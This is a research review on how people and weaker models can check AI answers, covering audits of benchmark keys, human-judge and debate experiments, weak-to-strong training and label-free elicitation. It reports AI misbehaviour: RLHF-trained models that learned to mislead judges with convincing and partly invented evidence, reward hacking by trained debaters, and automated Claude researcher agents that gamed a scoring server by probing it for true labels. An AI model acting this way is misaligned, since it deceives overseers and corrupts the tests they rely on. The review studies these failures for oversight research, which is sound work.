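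The effect of a wrong key also depends on the training method. Under GRPO, the method that compares each answer with others to the same question, the model learns nothing from a wrong key if no answer matches it, because every answer gets zero. But if one of 16 answers matches the wrong key and the other 15 are true, the false answer gets about +3.87 and each true one about −0.26. If four of the 16 match the key, each of those four gets only +1.73, so training pushes hardest towards a false answer when the model rarely gives it.

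The auditors tested models on these keys but didn't train any on them, so their results don't show how large this effect is in practice. The results do show, however, that a 10% error rate is not a pessimistic assumption for questions this hard.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Some questions have no answer key to audit. Physicists have disagreed for almost forty years about why cuprates, a class of copper compounds, conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures (up to about −140 °C). *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) describes a study by Google, Cornell and Harvard in which twelve specialists wrote 67 questions on this subject, such as what evidence supports one of the competing theories. The specialists scored answers from six AI systems without knowing which system wrote each one. They gave 2 for good, 1 for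 acceptable and 0 for bad on qualities such as balance, completeness and use of evidence.

The two systems with the highest overall scores both worked from a fixed library of 1,726 sources, while the other four could search the web. The library was built from 15 review articles that the specialists had chosen, so a high score partly reflects access to work the panel considers important. The panel could still identify ordinary mistakes, such as the systems' frequent failure to recognise that later work had disproved a hypothesis. The systems date from late 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

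The panel could not give a system credit for being right about the mechanism, because nobody knows the mechanism. Scoring for balance might even penalize a correct answer, since a specialist who wanted a fair account of every side would probably mark down an answer that correctly called one theory true and the others false. Training on such scores would produce a good guide to the current debate, which would be useful to a graduate student but wouldn't explain the mechanism.

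When no answer key exists, specialists can ask narrower questions that have definite answers. Venugopalan and Kim present CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, as a more rigorous successor to the superconductivity study. Ansari and colleagues audited the benchmark and found faults in 30 questions. They repaired 29 and dropped one.

### Who found the errors?

People confirmed and corrected these errors, but earlier reviews by people alone had missed many of them. Every task in SWE-bench Verified had passed review by three experts, and FrontierMath's mathematicians had found errors in only 1 problem in 20 on a second review. The large corrections came after reviewers used AI systems to look for errors or, as with SWE-bench Verified, checked the tasks that AI systems had failed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had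 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then carried out a human review before publishing the figure of 42%.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) separates the human and AI contributions more clearly. The team translated 50 published theorems into a formal language that a computer can check, and people reviewed the translations. Two AI models then looked for mistakes and found errors in 11 of the 50 translations. In another 7 cases, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team checked these findings themselves and fixed the problems.

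On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers judged more tasks to be broken than the AI agents did, and more often found several faults in one task. The engineers formed an opinion from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they saw the AI analysis, so their agreement with it is better evidence that it was right. Checking a fault is also easier than finding one. An engineer who might never have noticed that a test requires a function name the task doesn't mention can confirm it in minutes.

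However, the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the AI filter had flagged, so any flaws it missed in the other 445 are still there. Reviewing a random sample of those 445 would give an estimate of how many flaws remain. Models may also share the blind spots of the people who wrote an answer key, in which case neither would notice the error.

The experts in these audits could recognise an error once someone pointed it out, which is not always possible with new science. FutureHouse checked answers against published research. If a geologist in 1930 had written an exam question whose answer was that Africa and South America were once joined, such an audit would probably have marked it as an error.

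## Experiments with human judges

Several specialist engineers audited each programming task. People who rate a model's outputs often have less knowledge and much less time. Researchers test how well such people do by asking them questions with known answers, withholding the answers and counting the mistakes.

### Skilled people outside their own field

Rein and colleagues (2023) created GPQA, the set of difficult science questions mentioned earlier, for experiments with human judges. Its 448 multiple-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and their writers had or were working towards doctorates in these subjects. Other specialists in the same subject answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. People with similar training in a different subject answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half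 an hour per question on average.

Guessing among the four options would have given 25%. If these outsiders either found the answer or guessed at random, the share of questions for which they found it, k, follows from

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.34 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = 0.12$$

So half an hour with a search engine produced the answer about one time in eight.

GPQA Diamond is a selection of 198 questions that specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on it in 2023, and leading models have since passed 90%. Suppose a physicist checks such a model's chemistry answers by working out each question and accepting the model's answer if it matches. At the outsiders' success rate, the physicist would accept 34% of the model's right answers and, if the physicist's errors were spread evenly across the wrong choices, 22% of its wrong ones. The half-hour check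 would therefore do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

GPQA tests whether people can find an answer themselves, but a model usually gives an argument for its answer. That argument might help a judge recognize a right answer, or it might make a wrong one look right.

### Does training on feedback make errors harder to see?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported the first direct test of this, using two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several readers with no time limit had already decided which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

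The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wen and colleagues first taught them to imitate good examples and then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One predicted how people had rated arguments of this kind, and the other predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The judges used a similar method, trying two or three simple tests of their own. The results of the two easiest tests correlated with the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

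The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language. They had 3 minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on inputs of their choice. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

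Reinforcement learning made the judges approve of more outputs. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, while the share of outputs that were actually correct barely moved. The judges made more mistakes, and in particular accepted more wrong outputs:

| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
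|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on questions with two options is worse than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after, so the rise doesn't reflect a change in which questions it failed. All the later rates are higher than the 40% used as the pessimistic case in the earlier calculation about bold claims.

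After training, wrong answers generally came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and wrong programs were harder to follow and more likely to pass the simple tests that judges thought of. The programming judges spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and tried slightly more tests, yet nine of the ten made more errors than before. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward that marked correctness perfectly, the models became more accurate and the false positive rate rose far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

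They also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance on this model.

The time limits are a weakness. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words and takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so the judges could read perhaps a fifth of it in the time allowed. Untimed readers had found the right answers, and these judges might have too if given an hour. Wen and colleagues reply that much real feedback comes from untrained people who spend about a minute. That is true of some rating work, but scientists deciding whether to believe a new drug mechanism would take longer.

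### The dispute over the training

A more serious objection concerns how the models were trained. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the model could rarely have known the answer in the reading task. The training program cut each story off after about 480 tokens. The researchers had another AI model check the remaining text, and it rated the text insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. When the researchers reran the original set-up, the trained model gave one letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

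Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with general preferences, but gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. They also used a newer base model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they returned to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't improve, but the newer base model or the added reasoning must also explain part of the difference.

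Wen and colleagues stand by their result in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that a reward model without the story represents people who have no time to check a long source. Critics answer that the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary practice and mentioned neither feature.

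The critique does not affect the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from these trained models. It does undermine the claim that ordinary training would produce such models, at least for reading. The programming result has held up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if faults of this kind explained most of the effect in programming. They did not repeat any of the human judging.

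Neither team tested the combination that matters most for discoveries, in which the model has the whole story and the checker doesn't. In the original experiment, neither the model nor the checker had it, and in the corrected one both did. The 72% result shows that a small model will learn to answer correctly when its reward comes from a checker with access to the evidence, but it is weak evidence about a model that has more information than its checker.

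### Judges with an AI assistant

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to help human reviewers by criticizing computer code. Its training data included code into which people had inserted bugs. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than the reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The models are now old, but the experiment was early evidence that people can filter an AI system's criticism when they can check the reported fault themselves.

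In law or medicine, a layman usually has only the model's answers to go on. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After a first guess, each person could question an older OpenAI model freely before answering again. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that the model's answer was right for three of the four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

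People got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong. Of these participants, 72 answered it correctly and 120 (62.5%) sided with the model's wrong answer. When the model was right, people agreed with it about 82% of the time. They were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to agree with a right answer as with a wrong one, which is far too small a difference to pick out true discoveries when most bold claims are false. Of the 72 correct answers, 20 owed nothing to good judgement, because the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40 cases, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways.

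Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. This made them more sceptical. During the conversation, they multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5 for the other participants. Someone who started at even odds would therefore end at 74% rather than 83%. The sceptical group did better on questions where the model was wrong, but it scored 73% overall, which was not significantly better than the other group's 69%. Sceptical judges also reject some of the model's right answers, so scepticism helps most when the model is often wrong.

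In a second experiment, people checked a newer model's long answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A research plan written by the model did not help overall.

An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging, because people working with a model did better than both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that much of the success came from people answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise believing the model. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. When the AI system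 was better than the person, the two together typically did worse than the AI system alone.

### Debate with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for an assigned answer. The assigned answer is wrong half the time.

In the earliest trials, in 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories. Results improved when the debaters could read and quote from the story but the judge couldn't see it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But a quotation that the judge knows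 to be genuine is strong evidence, and a scientist defending a new theory may have no comparable evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden document. It used ten scientific and technological subjects, such as black hole images and quantum computers, with ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. In the true statement, the government restricted an existing market by banning such flights, while in the false one it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides in three rounds of at most 100 words each.

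The study covers 507 people recruited online, none of them specialists. Each first stated a general belief, for example about whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed, and roughly half in each condition held the false one. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the method had no effect, adjusted for the number of comparisons:

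| Method | Right before | Right after | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 0.369 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
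| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Of the 92 judges in the main debate condition, 19 changed from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 changed from right to wrong. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, 16 changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Yet the consultant raised judges' confidence more, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate. A developer who took the judges' confidence as a sign of quality would have preferred consultancy to debate.

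The 16-point gain probably overstates how much debate helps. The group started at 41.3%, which is below chance and presumably reflects some bad luck that a second attempt would tend to undo. The people who later joined discussions had also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Including them gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. That gain of 10 points is a sounder estimate and still a real improvement.

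The advantage over consultancy is less certain than the table suggests. The final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, differ by 9 points with a standard error of nearly 8, so chance could easily account for the gap. The changes within the two groups differ by 19 points with a standard error of about 9, which is better evidence of an advantage, though this rough comparison is not adjusted for multiple tests.

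### What people believed beforehand

People who started with the false general belief gained the most from debate. Their accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%, so they still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. People with the true belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, because the groups are small. The judges held mild beliefs about unfamiliar subjects and had no stake in them. The neurologists in the earlier example, who had all learned the same false theory, would presumably be harder to persuade.

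Voting looks impressive at 65.3%, but Carro and colleagues did not assemble any juries. They grouped people into threes afterwards, from those who had read the same debate, and calculated what each group would have decided. If each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With p at 59%, this gives about 63%, and the simple vote achieved 62.5%, as expected for judges who err independently. When p is below one half, the same formula predicts that voting lowers accuracy. Judges with the false general belief were right 44% of the time, for which the formula gives 41%. Groups in which such judges had the majority reached about 42%, while the other groups reached 83%.

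Judges did not become more accurate when they discussed the question with one another as well as seeing the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose again. After a debate, more confident judges were still more likely to be right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were right 75% of the time, although they made up little more than a quarter of all judges.

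Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one statement would help people judge another on the same subject. This would matter for discoveries, because people can't hold a debate about every consequence of a new idea. Accuracy on the second statement was 58.4% (confidence interval 49% to 67%), compared with 50.6% on the first statement before the debate, but the difference was not statistically significant. They read the similarity to the main debate result (57.6%) as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the groups were so small that true accuracy in the two conditions could differ by more than 10 points in either direction.

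Some of the answers may also be wrong. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from sources such as NASA but did not have specialists verify them, and the audits of answer keys show that even specialists can miss many errors. One general belief they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which transplant surgeons might dispute.

### AI judges gained little

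Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models, which mostly knew the facts already. Without seeing a debate, five commercial models chose the true statement between about 85% and 93% of the time. A person who had asked one of them and believed its answer would have done far better than the best human jury. Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should have to beat simple deference to the model. Debate is meant for cases where deference isn't safe because the model may be dishonest. A consultant who must lie half the time is one way to imitate such a model. But the experiment gives no reason to prefer a debate when the model is honest and knows the answer.

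After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the other three commercial models hardly changed. Three small open models got worse, one falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

To imitate mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then improved GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve overall, because debate pushed it further towards its assigned belief. Its score rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. This may reflect instruction-following more than reasoning, since the researchers told the model both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons.

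Panels of AI judges were no more reliable. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a case, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and they gave up a right answer more often (26%) than a wrong one (18%). Panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas did improve through discussion, from 58% to 64%. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

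Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why debate helped people but not well-informed models, and why it helped more in the trials with a hidden story. If so, debate works partly by supplying facts, and it should help less when a judge already has the facts but holds the wrong theory.

None of these debaters had trained against their judges. Wen and colleagues' judges were more accurate before the model's reinforcement learning than after it, so accuracy with untrained debaters may not last once the judges' verdicts become the reward. Early results from training debaters are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge made models more accurate in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found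 that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback, where reward hacking means getting high scores for work that doesn't do what the developers wanted.

### Questions that somebody could already answer

In every one of these experiments, somebody already knew the right answer. Specialists had written the GPQA questions, readers without a time limit had established the answers to the reading questions, and published sources supplied the facts about supersonic aircraft. The judges lacked time or training, and more of either would have let them reach the right answer. The results therefore apply to claims that take a lot of time or training to check. People judge such claims badly without help, and debate helps somewhat.

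These results can't be carried over to claims that people can't yet check, because the known answer gave the honest debater evidence to cite, as well as letting the researchers mark the verdicts. For example, the debater who said that America had restricted an existing market could mention that Concorde was in commercial service, which the opponent had to explain away. A debater arguing for continental drift in 1925 could not have cited the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, because they had not yet been discovered.

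Researchers could also run debates on open questions, such as the outcome of a drug trial whose results are due next year, and score the verdicts once the results are known. The judges could then be specialists, and the honest side would have no documented answer to cite.

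## Experiments with weaker models in the human's place

Human judges are slow and expensive, and researchers can't choose how far their knowledge is behind the AI system's. Researchers can instead use a small AI model to represent people and a much larger one to represent a system that has gone beyond what people know. The large model trains on labels from the small one, many of which are wrong. The researchers have the correct labels, so they can measure whether the large model's answers end up closer to those or to the small model's labels.

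### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this kind of experiment at OpenAI. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on true labels and had it label a new set of examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have achieved with a perfect supervisor. The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

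$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it already has relevant abilities before it sees the supervisor's labels. Suppose a small model's labels are used to train a large model to judge whether film reviews are favourable. The large model has already been trained on many reviews, so it may find it easier to learn to identify favourable reviews than to predict the small model's answers. The labels then only need to indicate which of its existing abilities to use.

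The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
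| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the answers' text, without ratings: a gain of roughly 10–20% |

The reward for confidence encourages the student to keep its own answer when it disagrees with the label. This works if the student's answer is usually better than the label, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the two models were close in size. With intermediate models, the smallest model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which labels examples for the next. This helped in chess, but it helped little with the language tasks and not at all with preferences.

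Preference prediction is the task that most resembles how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Its "true" labels are also human opinions, so even a PGR of 100% would only mean that the student had learned what people like. In chess, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap under the same supervisor, which is a bad sign for supervising ever more capable models.

### How many mistakes the students copied

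A PGR of 50% can hide a lot of copying. In the example above, suppose each question has two possible answers and the student repeats 90% of its supervisor's correct labels. To be right 75% of the time, it must also repeat 47.5% of the wrong ones:

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.475) = 0.75$$

This student would agree with its supervisor on 73% of questions, although the supervisor is right on only 60%. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must have copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found high agreement on all three kinds of task, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

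When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training, then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 points to the PGR on language tasks and about 5 on preferences, but finding that moment requires true labels. The reward for confidence reduced the problem, mainly because students then copied fewer mistakes. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers.

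Later theory explains some of this. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. A supervisor that is right 80% of the time but whose errors all follow one learnable pattern could produce a worse student than one that is right 70% of the time with scattered errors.

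Researchers disagree about why students improve on their labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student has more capacity, its training discourages it from fitting the labels closely, or training stops before it has absorbed the errors. The paper adds the number of labelled examples as a separate factor. If early stopping or a shortage of labels is responsible, more human feedback could make a model worse by teaching it the raters' mistakes more thoroughly.

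*Trust Functions* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, also notes that students trained this way still tend to do worse than those trained on true labels. It says that confident wrong labels are especially harmful when the later questions differ from the training questions. Both conditions can apply to discoveries, since experts may be confidently wrong about a claim unlike those they trained the model on.

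### Anthropic's automated researchers

In the recent paper *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which could propose ideas, run experiments and share findings. The student model had 4 billion parameters and its supervisor had half a billion. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

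Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% after five more days, with a combined 800 hours of work and a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines its label with the student's own opinion. Say the student is 90% sure that reply B is better, while the supervisor picks A and is right about 60% of such pairs. The probability that A is better is then

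$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 14\%$$

The student therefore trains mostly on answer B. The supervisor contributes little here, and the method succeeds because the student's own prediction was already good.

The 97% should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to suit the test questions. Some agents went further and worked out true labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. On mathematics problems, an agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. The researchers hadn't foreseen any of these tricks, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they detected and disqualified the entries.

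Tasks that the agents had not worked on are a fairer test. On these, the agents' best method reached 94% for checking mathematics and 47% for checking code. Another method reached 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the student's first guesses were much weaker. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They tested only one idea there and attribute the small gain to their simple way of extracting the model's opinions.

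The agents knew which ideas worked because the server had the true labels, which would not be available for a model that goes beyond its checkers. Developers could choose a method using questions with known answers and then apply it to questions without known answers, but the method that failed on code shows that this is risky.

### What the small model leaves out

The analogy may make weak-to-strong generalisation look easier than it will be with people. Language models train on large amounts of human writing, so they learn to predict what people say, including their mistakes. The large models in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models. A student supervised by people may therefore more easily become a human simulator, and the finding that larger students copy their supervisors less may not hold. Burns and colleagues suggest having nine-year-olds supervise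 today's best models to test whether human errors have different effects.

The large models had also probably read human answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones. If so, a weak label only has to prompt the student to recall what people have already written, which is impossible for a new discovery. To test whether the student needed such recall, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet. But people can easily tell what is in a photograph, so the test shows only that a student can recover human knowledge it has never read.

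### Checking answers against one another

Researchers can find some errors without knowing the correct answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for sets of answers that cannot all be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A model that breaks this rule is wrong at least once, though the check doesn't reveal which answer is wrong.

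Chess suits this kind of test because the best programs are far stronger than any person, yet beginners understand the rules. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. Across 200,000 such positions, however, doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

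Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Deliberately searching for bad positions found up to nine times more failures than random sampling. A random sample can therefore miss errors that are rare but easy to find by searching for them.

Language models were much less consistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast sporting records for successive years. A world record for the 100 metres can only stay the same or get faster, but the forecasts moved in both directions, so some of them had to be wrong whatever happened in the races.

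These checks catch careless errors, but they can't distinguish a consistent false theory from a discovery. If Argentina's true chance of winning the title were 10%, a model that gave 50% for the title and 90% for the group stage would still be consistent. Leela could misjudge a position and all its rotations by the same amount. A model that reasoned carefully from Lorentz's aether theory would also have rarely contradicted itself.

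### Reading beliefs from a model's internals

One attempt to find out what a model believes without relying on its answers also uses consistency. As a language model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns activations into an estimate, such as the probability that the sentence is true. Fitting a probe normally requires examples with known labels.

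Contrast-consistent search, which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, needs no labels. It takes a question and makes two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". Exactly one of them is right, so the probe's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. The search looks for a probe that keeps this penalty small:

$$\left[p(\text{yes}) - (1 - p(\text{no}))\right]^2$$

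Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.49. Giving both versions 0.5 would make this penalty zero, so a second penalty rules that out.

But other properties besides truth can also satisfy the consistency condition. A character in the text who has an opinion, for example, also agrees with exactly one of the two versions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the condition, and their experiments produced probes that followed other prominent features instead of knowledge. "What a neurologist would say" also satisfies it, so a probe that followed that feature would be perfectly consistent about the blood-pressure drug but give the wrong answer.

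Labels help rule out such features. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer normally otherwise. They then tried to read the right answer from the activations while the model was giving the wrong one. Their best probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to fit it.

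This is good evidence that a model can compute a right answer but output a wrong one, and that people can sometimes recover the right one. But the researchers planted the mistakes themselves, and the models still needed the right answers for questions that didn't mention Bob. Even a perfect probe can't correct a false theory that the model has learned as true.

A newer approach uses the model's own labels for training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. Their score for a set is

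$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labels}) - \text{contradictions}$$

where yᵢ is the label on claim xᵢ and α sets the balance between the two parts. If the labels all follow one idea that the model already has, such as whether the arithmetic is correct, it can guess a hidden label from the rest. The second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both labelled true.

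In tests of arithmetic and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on the true ones. The most relevant test used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. People picked out the man's post only 60% of the time, while the model did so 80% of the time, the same as with true labels. The model thus outdid human checkers without their help. But the answers were still within human knowledge, since the bloggers had stated their own gender, and the model had presumably learned the relevant patterns from human writing.

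The method fails when the model has no existing concept that matches the task. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than guessing. The method could fail for the same reason on a discovery that needs a new concept.

Another danger is that the model represents the right concept, but a different one is more prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of these techniques on data that made such confusion likely. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most techniques lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the techniques produced labels that matched the statements' political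 leaning better than whether they were true.

The methods also failed to show when a question had no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions and hoped the methods would be confident only about the mathematics, but they were about as confident about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training itself, and they admit that the mixture is unrealistic. But this kind of overconfidence would be dangerous for claims that people can't yet check, because no true label would expose it.

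### Asking a second model

A second model may detect an error that the first one can't. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and measure the probability that a second model assigns to the answer. In one example, the first model confidently answered 1942 when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. The second model assigned that year a low probability, which correctly marked the answer as suspect.

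They judged the signal by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. On a broad multiple-choice exam, it did so 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be more capable than the first on this exam, and a different model of the same size could work well. On some trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was the better guide. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and all the questions had known answers.

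Checking for disagreement between the two models misses any error they both make. It also wrongly flags true claims that contradict the literature, such as the drug proposal.

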